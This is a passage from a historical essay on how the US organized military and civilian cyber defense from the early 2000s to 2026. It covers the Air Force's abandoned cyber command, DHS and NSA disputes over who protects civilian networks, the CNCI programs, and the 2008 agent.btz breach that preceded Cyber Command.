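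Much of JTF-CNO's work on attack was preparation. Its staff worked out who could authorize an attack, how commanders would control it, and how to turn a hacking tool into a weapon. They also supported more than 15 exercises and operations. By October 2002 the task force had more than 100 people, about four times its original size.

That month the Pentagon merged Space Command into Strategic Command, and the task force went with it. In August 2003 Admiral James Ellis, the head of Strategic Command, gave the attack mission to a new staff at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. In June 2004 the defenders merged with DISA's monitoring center and the department's computer emergency response team to form JTF-GNO, under DISA's director. General James Cartwright succeeded Ellis that summer. In 2005, according to SpaceNews, he replaced the attack staff with the larger Joint Functional Component Command-Network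 Warfare, under the NSA's director.

The separation therefore began in 2003 and ended in 2004 or 2005. A single task force had handled both attack and defense for only 28 months, counting from the formal renaming, not the four years you would get from the usual dates.

It made sense to assign defense to DISA, which could repair the networks it defended, and attack to the NSA, which already had the necessary skills. But the defenders and attackers now worked in different organizations.

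Cartwright described the result at an Air Force conference in February 2007. He said that separate groups handled attack, network defense and electronic warfare and did not share information effectively, an arrangement he called "dysfunctional" (Nextgov, *Cartwright*, 2007). Defenders acted only after an attack, and the response took two or three weeks, no faster than the reporting in Eligible Receiver ten years earlier.

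All three groups reported to Cartwright, and he had created one of them, so he had little to gain by exaggerating their failings. Apparently, sharing a superior was not enough to make them work together. In March he told the House Armed Services Committee that the groups were at or near full capability. But in his written testimony, *Statement of General James E. Cartwright* (2007), he complained that most of the effort to defend military networks had gone into measures such as firewalls and antivirus software, which were only "marginally effective" against sophisticated adversaries. He compared this approach to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. He wanted to act against attackers before they reached US networks and asked Congress for help with the legal and technical barriers. He gave no figures, so it is impossible to say how many intrusions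 a combined organization would have stopped.

JTF-GNO's history credits the defenders with limiting the damage from the Nimda, Slammer and Blaster worms. But those worms spread between 2001 and 2003, before JTF-GNO existed, so that success is not evidence that the split worked.

### The Air Force's plan

On 7 December 2005 Michael Wynne, the Air Force's civilian secretary, and General Michael Moseley, its chief of staff, sent airmen a new mission statement, to "fly and fight in Air, Space, and Cyberspace." Moore (2014), an Air Force intelligence officer who interviewed many of the people involved for his thesis *From Conception to Birth*, writes that the new wording reflected an intention to organize, train and equip forces for cyberspace.

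A task force led by Lani Kass, an Air Force adviser, spent about a year studying what such forces would do. On 1 November 2006 Moseley ordered Lieutenant General Robert Elder, the commander of the Eighth Air Force, to prepare the way for a new major command. Wynne made the plan public that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Wynne wanted the cyber command to be a major command, one of the Air Force's top-level divisions, which have their own budgets and a strong voice in promotions. It would rank with Air Combat Command, which supplies fighter units, and Air Force Space Command, which was separate from the joint headquarters that had owned the task force. A numbered air force, such as Elder's, is one level below a major command and supplies joint commanders with units ready to fight. The Air Force had taken major command status away from its communications command in 1991. Moore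 writes that restoring it for cyberspace would show Congress, the other services and skeptical airmen that the Air Force was serious.

The Eighth Air Force, famous for bombing Germany in the Second World War, still had bombers and had also been responsible for information operations since 2000. Its 67th Network Warfare Wing had recently taken control of security centers in ten locations. In 2007, General Ronald Keys, the head of Air Combat Command, said he wanted to keep the cyber units under his own command until the new one was ready, because people in Washington would either refuse to support a new organization or try to get money from it.

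Wynne announced a provisional command on 18 September 2007, with Major General William Lord in charge and Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana as its temporary home. The plan that the service published the following March, in the U.S. Air Force's *Officials detail scope, units of AFCYBER command* (2008), called for 541 headquarters positions, a new numbered air force called the 24th, and more than 65 squadrons in four wings:

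- the 67th Network Warfare Wing, which already existed;
- the 688th Information Operations Wing, a new name for the organization that had grown out of the Information Warfare Center in San Antonio;
- the 689th Cyberspace Wing, made up mostly of communications units;
- the 450th Electronic Warfare Wing, which would work with aircraft that jam radar and radio signals.

The Joint Chiefs' 2006 definition of cyberspace covered jamming aircraft. But two months after the Air Force published its plan, the Defense Department adopted a narrower definition centered on networks, which did not clearly cover the electronic warfare wing.

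The command was due to begin operating on 1 October 2008, still without a permanent base. Wynne told Congress that he did not want a headquarters from "the Napoleonic era," and planners proposed spreading the staff across existing bases. Scott Air Force Base in Illinois, for instance, would have had 69 of the positions and Barksdale 36. This saved the cost of moving people, but states still competed for the headquarters. Zetter (2008) reported in *Air Force Halts Cyber Command Program* that governors courted the Air Force for the jobs and federal money, and that the program's mission had been vague from the beginning. The Air Force meanwhile advertised the command on television and talked about a presence in all 50 states.

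### The stop order

On 30 August 2007, less than three weeks before Wynne announced the provisional command, a B-52 bomber flew to Barksdale with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wing. The crew thought the missiles carried no nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for more than a day. The bomber belonged to the Eighth Air Force, which was also planning for cyberspace. In March 2008 the Pentagon disclosed that the military had also mistakenly shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan. In June Gates asked Wynne and Moseley to resign, so the Air Force lost both leaders who had started the cyber command.

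On 11 August 2008 the Air Force stopped transferring people, money and units to its Cyber Command. Nextgov's *Air Force suspends Cyber Command program* (2008) quoted an internal email ordering the halt until the new leaders could decide what the command should do. General Norton Schwartz became chief of staff the next day. Air Force officials denied suspending the program and said they were only considering a delay, according to eWeek's *Georgia Under Cyber Assault, but U.S. Air Force Considers Delaying Cyber Command*. Russia was at war with Georgia that week, and hackers were attacking Georgian government websites.

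At a conference that fall, Air Force leaders gave up on the major command and decided to create only the 24th Air Force, with as many as 8,000 people, under Air Force Space Command. It began work in August 2009, two months after Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, and became the Air Force's contribution to that joint headquarters. Moore calls it much weaker than the organization Wynne had envisioned, but he found little evidence that a major command would have done the job better.

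### Nuclear weapons or rival services?

The plan stopped in the summer of 2008 because the nuclear failures had removed the men who wanted it. The failures also made it harder to find the new command a home, because the Air Force decided that Eighth Air Force should concentrate on nuclear forces. *Leadership* (2008), on the commentary site StrategyPage, claimed that many people meant for the cyber command were going to a new nuclear command instead. *The Cyber Menace* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said the decisions about the two commands were unrelated. The magazine had interviewed Brigadier General Mark Schissler, the Air Staff's director for cyber operations, while StrategyPage named no sources, so the magazine's account is better supported. Still, a service under orders to fix its handling of nuclear weapons had good reason not to build two major commands at once.

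Opponents of a separate cyber service still cite the provisional command's fate. A writer for War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, used it to warn of overload. Congress has ordered the National Academies to study creating such a service, according to FDD's *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* (2025).

Other services had objected almost from the start. Some officers called the plan a power grab, and the Army and Navy had their own cyber specialists. An unnamed Air Force source told Nextgov that the suspension may have come from Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who wanted a larger role for the Navy. The claim is plausible because Mullen had led the Navy until 2007, but no document supports it, and the source belonged to the service whose plan had just been suspended. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, told Nextgov that the Navy's network organizations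 had led the way and that the Army operated in cyberspace every day in Iraq and Afghanistan. He suspected that the Air Force was paying for its own publicity.

In a May 2008 memo, Gordon England, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote that every part of the department needed to operate in cyberspace, so the domain did not belong to "any one particular department or component." The memo came a month before Gates removed Wynne and Moseley. The Pentagon's directive assigning roles to the services did not mention cyberspace, so the Air Force had no formal claim to it.

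But England had not told the Air Force how to organize its own people. The Air Force could have had a cyber command of any rank without being in charge of cyberspace, just as the Army and the Marine Corps both have aircraft. The other services' resistance therefore explains why the Air Force could not lead the whole department, but it explains less well why the Air Force chose a numbered air force over a major command.

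That choice also had support inside the Air Force. Leaders seriously considered a numbered air force (NAF) for cyber and information operations in 1999, and Kass's task force listed it as an option in 2006. One general involved in the 1999 discussions said, "You go to war with a NAF, not a major command." Moore concludes that the 24th Air Force came out of bargaining within the organization. If Wynne and Moseley had kept their jobs, the Air Force would probably have opened its major command on schedule, but the Army and Navy would still have refused to take orders from it.

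Schissler said that people had misunderstood Wynne, who had meant "a wake-up call, not a takeover." Wynne may have meant that, but the Air Force had bought television time to describe itself as the defender of cyberspace, and it should have expected its rivals to see a takeover bid.

### The Navy turns down its own reformers

The Navy had a similar argument, with much less publicity. In 2006 Mullen, then the chief of naval operations, asked the Strategic Studies Group, a small panel of selected officers, to study what cyberspace meant for the Navy. The group reported in 2008, after Mullen had left the post. It recommended a new community of cyber warfare officers, equal to those who fought on ships, in submarines and in aircraft. The Navy would train them "to be warfighters, not administrators," and teach them command as well as technical skills.

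Mullen and his successor, Admiral Gary Roughead, rejected the idea. Both saw cyberspace as part of the larger problem of how the Navy handled intelligence and information. The Navy's cryptologists, who intercept and decode foreign signals, supported them because they considered computer attack and defense part of their own work. Their claim had merit. In 2004 the Navy had created an enlisted specialty in networks within cryptology and moved more than 240 technicians into it, and in 2005 it had renamed its cryptologic officers "information warfare officers." A separate community would have taken over work the cryptologists were already doing.

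The Navy had turned down a new kind of warfighter, but it gave cyber work a higher status once Gates required each service to support Cyber Command. It revived the 10th Fleet, which had directed the campaign against German submarines in the Second World War without any ships of its own. The fleet's success had depended on intelligence, so its name linked computer networks to something naval officers already admired. The Navy put all its network organizations under the new headquarters and chose Vice Admiral Barry McCullough, a traditional surface warfare officer, as its first commander.

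White (2019) argues in *Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation* that such differences arise when senior leaders give little clear direction. Groups within each service then interpret a new technology through their own past experience and bargain over it until one version fits the service's main culture. This explanation fits the Navy well but the Air Force less well, because the Air Force's push came from the top and the bargaining came after Gates had removed the men behind it.

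### Did the rivalry cause the delay?

Competition certainly delayed the Air Force. It spent more than two years planning a major command and ended up with the kind of organization it had considered in 1999. It is harder to show that the competition set back the military as a whole. Cartwright wanted to combine attack and defense in 2007, and nothing suggests that the Air Force's plan stopped him. An Air Force command could not have combined the two anyway, because the defenders worked for DISA's director and the attackers for the NSA's.

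The services' refusal to take direction from one another mattered more. It had limited JTF-CND's powers in 1998, and ten years later it left the Pentagon with few candidates to take sole charge of cyberspace. A joint command was the obvious compromise because every service could supply forces without working for a rival. The Air Force's failure may have made that compromise easier by showing that no service could get the job alone, although the officials who later chose a joint command had other reasons.

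The evidence is better that the bid kept attention on cyberspace. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lord said in 2008 that his staff had worked out which capabilities belonged in a cyber organization and had "laid the foundation" for whatever came next. He was defending his own work, but Moore found that the 24th Air Force largely followed Elder's blueprint. When Gates asked the services for cyber forces in 2009, the Air Force already had a plan and much of a staff.

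The bid may also have pushed the other services, but this is less clear. Mullen commissioned the Navy's study in 2006, the year Wynne announced his command, but the timing could be a coincidence. The Army later went further than the Air Force or the Navy by creating a cyber branch. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* calls rivalry between services "an incomplete explanation" for that decision and gives more credit to a small group of reformers inside the Army.

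## Who was supposed to defend civilian networks between 2003 and 2010?

While the services competed to lead in cyberspace, they all depended on power companies, telephone carriers and internet providers that the military did not control. Outside advisers had been warning the Pentagon about this dependence since 1994. In 1996 Congress's auditors also reported that an attacker who cut off major communications or power systems could disrupt military operations badly enough to threaten national security, as Warner recounts.

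The NSA had the most skill for the job. The Clinton administration's cybersecurity strategy called it "uniquely qualified" because it could analyze serious intrusions in depth and was the only organization able to connect them to foreign signals intelligence. But the law and many Americans' distrust of spy agencies were reasons to give the job to a civilian agency.

The Reagan administration had already tried to give the Pentagon a large role. In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive drafted by Vice Admiral John Poindexter, his deputy national security adviser. According to Washingtonian's *Hacking the Bad Guys*, it created a committee under a senior Pentagon official, with members from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the military services. The committee would look for private systems that held sensitive but unclassified information and, where appropriate, help the owners protect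 them. Privacy advocates called Poindexter a would-be "computer czar." Congress's auditors found the "sensitive" category so vague that it could cover harmless facts, and one witness told Congress that officials might classify flight safety reports. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave a civilian agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the job of setting security standards for the government's unclassified civilian systems.

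In February 2003 the Bush administration issued the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, which gave the lead to the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The strategy asked companies to cooperate voluntarily, so DHS was supposed to protect systems it did not own by persuading their owners.

### A cyber chief without authority

DHS put the work in a National Cyber Security Division, several levels below the secretary. Amit Yoran, a former executive at the security company Symantec, became its director in September 2003. Before him, special advisers at the White House had held the job, according to InformationWeek's *Homeland Security Cybersecurity Chief Abruptly Resigns*. The move to DHS therefore demoted the position. Yoran helped form the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), which collected and distributed information about attacks.

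Amit Yoran, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity chief, resigned on 30 September 2004 with a day's notice. In public he said only that the timing felt right, but CBS News' *Cybersecurity Chief Quits* reported that he had told industry colleagues the department paid too little attention to computer security. Schneier (2004) wrote in *News*, a post on his computer security blog, that the holder of the job "could only suggest, plead, and cheerlead." AP's *U.S. cybersecurity chief abruptly resigns, cites frustration* (2004) reported that technology companies and some members of Congress were pressing the administration at the time to give Yoran more authority and money.

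In May 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an audit of DHS's cybersecurity work. The auditors found that the department had started work on many of its 13 main responsibilities but had not fully met any. In July 2005 Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, announced a higher-ranking post, an assistant secretary for cybersecurity and telecommunications, but he did not fill it until September 2006.

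DHS had reasons to be slow, since it had just been assembled from 22 agencies and its leaders were preoccupied with terrorist attacks on aircraft and cities. But after the strategy gave it the lead, DHS took three and a half years to appoint an official with enough rank to speak for it on cybersecurity.

### McConnell's briefing

The push for a larger effort came from the intelligence agencies. Mike McConnell, a retired vice admiral, had directed the NSA in the 1990s, when it set up a unit for breaking into adversaries' networks. He then ran the intelligence business of the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, where his team worked with New York Stock Exchange officials on a report about how hackers could steal or alter banks' records. In February 2007 he became director of national intelligence, the official who oversees all the US intelligence agencies.

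According to Washingtonian, McConnell went to the Oval Office to ask permission to break into the communications networks of insurgents in Iraq. The meeting was scheduled for an hour, but President Bush agreed within 15 minutes. McConnell used the rest of the time to explain that other countries and groups could do the same to the United States. He said that if the 9/11 attackers had instead succeeded in a cyberattack on one US bank, the economic damage would have been about ten times as great.

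Bush asked Henry Paulson, his treasury secretary and the former head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, whether this was true. Paulson said it was, and that his worst fear at Goldman had been a hacker corrupting a major institution's data. Bush told McConnell to produce a plan within 30 days.

McConnell had advantages that Yoran had lacked. He could speak to the president directly, he had just described an attack that the United States itself could carry out, and someone the president trusted on banking immediately confirmed the danger.

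The account is a journalist's reconstruction, and it flatters McConnell. He also had a commercial interest in the subject, since he returned to Booz Allen after leaving government and his unit there sought cybersecurity contracts. In 2010 he was still warning audiences that a devastating attack on financial records could come as soon as the next day, according to AFCEA's *Once Again, a Catastrophic Homeland Attack May Loom* (2010).

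His comparison with 9/11 was a guess, since nobody had carried out such an attack. But US planners had already taken a similar danger seriously. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they rejected a plan to disable Saddam Hussein's banking system with a virus because it might spread to banks around the world.

The plan took much longer than 30 days. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2010), a review of the resulting program, dates Bush's order for a study of federal cybersecurity to May 2007. Senior officials from more than 20 agencies met twice a week for several months to work out what each agency did and what threats it faced. A White House committee took over in late 2007 and turned their work into projects, which Bush approved in a classified directive in January 2008.

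### The twelve projects

The directive established the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. It had twelve projects, each with at least one lead agency:

| Project | Purpose | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Internet Connections | Reduce the number of links between civilian agencies and the internet | Office of Management and Budget (OMB), DHS |
| EINSTEIN 2 | Scan agencies' internet traffic for malicious code | DHS |
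| EINSTEIN 3 | Block harmful traffic as it arrives | DHS, Defense |
| Research and development | Coordinate classified and unclassified research | White House science office |
| Connecting the centers | Link the government's cyber centers so that they share information | Director of national intelligence |
| Counterintelligence | Write a government-wide plan against foreign spying on networks | Director of national intelligence, Justice |
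| Classified networks | Reduce the risk of leaks from them | Defense, director of national intelligence |
| Education | Train federal specialists in attack and defense | DHS, Defense |
| "Leap-ahead" technology | Invest in risky research with large potential benefits | White House science office |
| Deterrence | Develop ways to discourage attacks | National Security Council |
| Supply chains | Manage the risk that suppliers' products are unsafe | DHS, Defense |
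| Public-private partnerships | Define the federal role in protecting critical infrastructure | DHS |

The first three projects depended on one another. Civilian agencies had thousands of connections to the internet, and according to Washingtonian the plan was to reduce them to fewer than a hundred. A sensor monitors only the traffic that passes it, so an intruder could avoid the sensors by using a connection without one. With fewer connections, DHS could monitor them all.

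The sensors were called EINSTEIN. The first version, which DHS had introduced in 2004, recorded which computers exchanged data, when and how much, but not what the data contained. Analysts could search these records for suspicious patterns, usually after the event. EINSTEIN 2 also examined the contents of the traffic and raised an alarm if they matched a known form of attack, but it could not block the traffic. EINSTEIN 3 was supposed to block harmful traffic immediately.

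Each version of EINSTEIN required the government to look more closely at what people sent to federal agencies, and the third also let it intervene. EINSTEIN 3 raised the most privacy concerns because it would read private citizens' messages to agencies and because the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, shared the lead on it. By the time of GAO's review, DHS had not published how it would protect privacy.

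The sensors were also likely to miss new attacks because, like the antivirus software that Cartwright had criticized in 2007, they worked by recognizing attacks that someone had already identified. The NSA could reduce this weakness by supplying descriptions of attack methods it had learned about by spying on foreign hackers. But the more DHS relied on these secrets, the more it relied on the NSA.

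Only the last project dealt directly with the problem that had worried the Pentagon's advisers in 1994, and its first task was to define the federal government's role. More than ten years after the Eligible Receiver exercise simulated attacks on power and telephone systems, the government still had not decided what it was supposed to do about such attacks.

### A secret program with an unknown cost

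The administration never published the initiative's total budget. Reported figures rose quickly, although they may not all have covered the same years or projects. In May 2008, Nextgov's *Cost of cybersecurity initiative to triple, panel reports* (2008) put the cost at $17 billion, nearly three times the original $6 billion. By September, Nextgov's *Unlocking the national cybersecurity initiative* (2008) reported that published figures ranged from $18 billion to $30 billion. Nextgov's *The Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2009) cited analysts who estimated $40 billion over several years.

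DHS requested only about $200 million for its share of the initiative in fiscal 2009. Pincus (2008) reported in the Washington Post article *Cybersecurity Will Take A Big Bite of the Budget* that the initiative was the largest single request in that year's intelligence budget. Even spread over ten years, $17 billion would be more than eight times DHS's request each year. Most of the money was therefore probably going to the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

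Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. The Senate Armed Services Committee complained in 2008 that nearly everything about the initiative was highly classified, and argued that this weakened deterrence because adversaries could not be discouraged by defenses and threats they did not know about. The House Intelligence Committee called the details vague. Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, who led the committee that oversaw DHS, had to follow up a classified hearing in March 2008 with written questions to get a few facts they could publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Details on the National Cyber Security Initiative*.

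There was a good case for keeping parts of the program secret. Washingtonian reported that Bush had also authorized an offensive component, and publishing how the sensors recognized attacks would have helped attackers evade detection. But the secrecy also covered projects that needed outside help to succeed. GAO found that the supply chain project, which presumably had to involve private companies, was entirely classified at the secret level or higher. State Department officials told the auditors that the directive's classification made it harder to work with outside organizations. DHS officials could not explain how they had decided what to make public.

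Aftergood (2010) reports in *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program* that the Obama administration released a declassified description of the initiative on 2 March 2010. Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, hoped it would help the government work with security companies and academics. Until then, the government had shared little about attacks for fear of exposing secrets, and companies had shared little for fear of damaging their reputations.

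### Beckstrom's resignation

Bush's directive also required DHS to set up a National Cyber Security Center to combine information from the government's other cyber centers. In March 2008 Rod Beckstrom, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur known for a book on the advantages of decentralized organizations, agreed to run it. Unlike Yoran, he reported directly to the secretary. He resigned on 6 March 2009.

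In his resignation letter, Beckstrom wrote that the NSA "currently dominates most national cyber-efforts" and called this a bad strategy. eWeek quoted him as saying he was unwilling to "subjugate" his center to the NSA. He also said there had been recent efforts to move his group into another facility, according to a Washington Post report that the blog War News Updates (2009) reposted. His letter identified the facility as an NSA site at Fort Meade.

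Beckstrom also wrote that his center had received only five weeks of funding, which he blamed on officials in DHS and OMB, according to Dark Reading's *National Cybersecurity Chief Quits In Dispute Over NSA's Role* (2009). If so, his own department and the White House budget office were part of the problem, as well as the NSA. AFP's *Top US cybersecurity official quits* (2009) reported DHS's reply that it had a strong relationship with the NSA. That did not address Beckstrom's complaint that the relationship was too unequal.

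GAO's findings support his view that the center was weak. In November 2009, almost two years after the directive, the center's acting director told auditors that it was still not fully operational and that nobody had clearly defined its responsibilities. Several other centers, including US-CERT in the same department, had many of the same duties.

### The case for the NSA and the case against it

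Supporters of putting the NSA in charge could point to a shortage of experts. The NSA already employed many of the best people in the field, and DHS would have had to compete with it and with private companies to hire its own. As late as 2012, General Keith Alexander, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, told Congress that the command and the country were critically short of skilled people. Spreading the available experts across several agencies could have left every agency too weak.

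The NSA could also learn about an attack before it reached the United States, because it collected intelligence on foreign hackers and could discover their tools and targets. DHS's sensors, by contrast, watched federal agencies' own connections.

Beckstrom made two arguments against NSA leadership. He told Waterman (2009), in *U.S. cybersecurity head quits, citing growing role of National Security Agency*, that making one organization responsible for protecting every government network was unwise for security reasons. He also argued that intelligence officers have a different culture from people who run or secure networks, according to *Director of United States National Cybersecurity Center Resigns, Citing Obstacles* (2009), the law firm Hunton's summary of his letter. An intelligence officer who discovers an intruder may want to watch him and learn more, while a network administrator usually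 wants him out. Keeping software flaws secret could also leave both civilian and military networks exposed.

His second argument was that having one organization handle both the security and the monitoring of the government's main networks could threaten democratic processes. The fear had a recent basis, since the New York Times had revealed in December 2005 that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without court warrants.

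The technical case for the NSA was strong for government-owned networks, where the main need was to recognize skilled foreign intruders. It was weaker for power companies and banks, which did not have to let the NSA in and often needed ordinary repairs and advice more than secret intelligence. Many also had customers who would object to a spy agency on their networks. But Beckstrom's argument had a practical weakness too, because a civilian agency could act as a check on the NSA only if it had the money and staff to do the job itself, and DHS had neither.

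### The White House review

Barack Obama had a personal reason to take cybersecurity seriously, because intruders had read his campaign's emails and files in 2008. McConnell had also briefed him after he won the Democratic nomination, and when Obama asked what else he should worry about, McConnell named cybersecurity.

In February 2009 Obama ordered a 60-day review of all federal cybersecurity work. The reviewers concluded that responsibility was spread across many agencies with overlapping authority, none with enough power to settle conflicts among them. On 29 May, less than four weeks before Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command, Obama said the government would treat the country's digital infrastructure as "a strategic national asset" and announced a White House coordinator.

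As a candidate, Obama had promised that the cybersecurity coordinator would report directly to him. Instead, the coordinator got "regular access" to the president and reported to both the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council, Larry Summers. According to Washingtonian, people close to the decision thought Summers wanted control over any new security regulations for business. Obama did not fill the post until December, when he chose Schmidt, who had also advised Bush.

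Over several days in July 2009, attackers disrupted public access to the websites of the Defense Department, DHS, the Federal Aviation Administration and other agencies. The acting White House adviser on cybersecurity said the government's response had been ad hoc and poorly coordinated.

In its March 2010 review, GAO cited the episode to support its recommendation that OMB define agencies' roles more clearly. OMB accepted GAO's five other recommendations but rejected this one because every project in the initiative already had a lead agency. GAO replied that naming a lead for each project did not settle who was in charge of protecting federal systems as a whole. GAO had the better argument. When John Hamre asked "Who's in charge?" about military networks in 1998, a list of who was responsible for each sensor program would not have answered him.

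The initiative's managers also lacked the power to resolve disputes. The director of national intelligence had set up a task force to coordinate the projects, but its acting director said it could only monitor agencies and report to the president. It tracked more than 80 measures, mostly of whether agencies delivered plans and other products on time. None measured whether the projects made federal computers more secure, and OMB planned to develop such measures only after the agencies had fully implemented the projects.

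Progress on the recommendations from Obama's review was also slow. In October 2010 GAO reported that the government had fully carried out two of them and was still working on 22.

### The 2010 agreement

In September 2010 Gates and Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, signed an agreement to share staff, which their departments announced that October. DHS would send a senior official to work at the NSA, along with specialists in law, privacy and civil liberties. The NSA and Cyber Command would send people to the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, a round-the-clock watch center that DHS had opened in 2009.

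The agreement gave DHS access to the NSA's skills without putting the NSA in charge of civilian networks. It formalized an arrangement from Bush's initiative, under which the NSA gave DHS "technical assistance." Washingtonian called the phrase a polite way of saying that most of the expertise for DHS's mission would come from the NSA. The privacy specialists partly addressed Beckstrom's concerns because they could object from inside the NSA, but they had no power to stop an operation.

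The agreement did not change either department's legal authority. DHS still could not order a power company to fix its computers, and neither could Cyber Command, whose orders applied to military networks. The military could help if DHS asked, but weaknesses in the civilian systems the military depended on remained mostly the owners' responsibility.

This dispute therefore explains little of the delay in creating Cyber Command, though it did limit what the new command could defend. Gates could combine the military's attackers and defenders without settling who protected the power grid, and he did so more than a year before signing the agreement with Napolitano.

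### Where responsibility stands in 2026

In 2018 Congress turned the part of DHS that handled this work into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, which Yoran never could. It mostly advises private companies and state governments, which can ignore its advice. In 2021 Congress also created the Office of the National Cyber Director, so the president now has a principal cybersecurity adviser whose position is established by law and not left to each president. The NSA and Cyber Command still share a commander and still have the most technical skill.

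CISA has less capacity than it had two years ago. Senators heard at a hearing on 19 November that its workforce had shrunk by nearly 1,000 employees, about a third, since President Trump returned to office in January 2025 (MeriTalk, *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*). The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another $385 million and about 867 positions, including from the agency's work with infrastructure operators. CISA had already reduced its help to those operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). In August, House Democrats asked GAO to determine what the agency could no longer do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*).

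The administration says CISA should concentrate on its core responsibilities, federal networks and critical infrastructure. Michael LoSapio, its nominee to run the agency, told senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security. He has a point, since the government spent billions on the 2008 initiative without measuring its results. Senator Elissa Slotkin replied that in July CISA had identified a threat to water systems and sent people out to give briefings on it. She said the proposed cuts would fall on the programs that give such warnings.

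In October CISA published a strategy that prioritizes the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. The strategy does not identify which services will receive less, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Small water companies and local governments may have the most to lose because they are least able to replace CISA's help.

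In November Trump replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, after outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, which had been installing urgent software fixes. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (Hindustan Times) cites a person familiar with the decision who said that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is running the office until the Senate confirms her, as *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) first reported. The office advises and coordinates but does not monitor networks, so this concentrates much less power than Beckstrom feared. But an intelligence chief is again leading civilian cyber policy, as McConnell did in 2007, and the nominee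 to replace him comes from the Defense Department.

On 25 November the White House said it would place its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. It said CISA had added more than 200 people in critical jobs and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even if all of them arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have hundreds fewer employees than in January 2025. Hiring may also be slow, since about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

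## Why did Operation Buckshot Yankee lead to a command when earlier intrusions did not?

While civilian agencies argued over who should protect the country's networks, malicious software got into the military's classified ones. In October 2008 NSA analysts found it on the network that the Defense and State departments use for classified messages, and on another that carries top-secret information to US officials around the world. Neither was supposed to be reachable from the public internet. Pentagon officials later called this the worst breach the military had ever suffered. Eight months after the discovery, Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command.

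The software, a worm named agent.btz, spread through thumb drives and other removable storage. When someone plugged an infected drive into a computer, a Windows feature called autorun could start the worm automatically. The worm copied itself onto the computer and then onto any other drive plugged into it. It could therefore reach a classified network that was physically separate from the internet if someone carried an infected drive there.

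### The fix and the cleanup

The most detailed account is a Washington Post article, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation. It describes a team of mostly young NSA specialists, formed in 2006 to hunt for suspicious activity on the government's secure networks. One of them noticed a program sending signals from inside a classified network. The program was a worm trying to reach a master computer for instructions on which files to take and how to send them out.

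The team took several days to determine that the breach was serious. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 October, Richard Schaeffer, the NSA's top official for protecting computer systems, told Keith Alexander, the agency's director, about it. That evening the NSA informed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy secretary of defense and leaders in Congress.

The analysts worked through the night on a way to shut down agent.btz by replying to the worm's requests for instructions. They first had to make sure that this would not disturb the programs commanders were using in Iraq and Afghanistan. On Saturday they loaded a server onto a truck, drove it to a nearby DISA office and ran a test. The copy of the worm on the server stopped working, less than a day after Alexander had heard about the problem.

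JTF-GNO, the task force responsible for defending the department's networks, had not found the worm or designed the remedy, but it carried out most of the cleanup, which was much slower. Technicians had to isolate infected computers, take them offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. Meanwhile, Tailored Access Operations, a secretive NSA unit that specialized in foreign spying, searched for agent.btz outside the military's networks. It found new versions and helped the defenders prepare for them.

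In November, the military banned thumb drives throughout the Defense Department. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the one that had brought the worm in.

New infections declined in early 2009, but the cleanup, which the military called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the ban on drives lasted until February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, whose Strategic Command oversaw the network defenders, recalled asking how many computers the military had and how they were configured, and still having no answer more than a month later.

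### Was it a foreign spy's attack?

Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn gave the Pentagon's official account almost two years after the discovery, in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a drive, which someone then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code spread through a network run by US Central Command, which was fighting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

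According to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010), Lynn added few new details to the widespread coverage of 2008. But he now publicly attributed the code to a foreign intelligence agency, and some of the people who had fought the worm doubted him.

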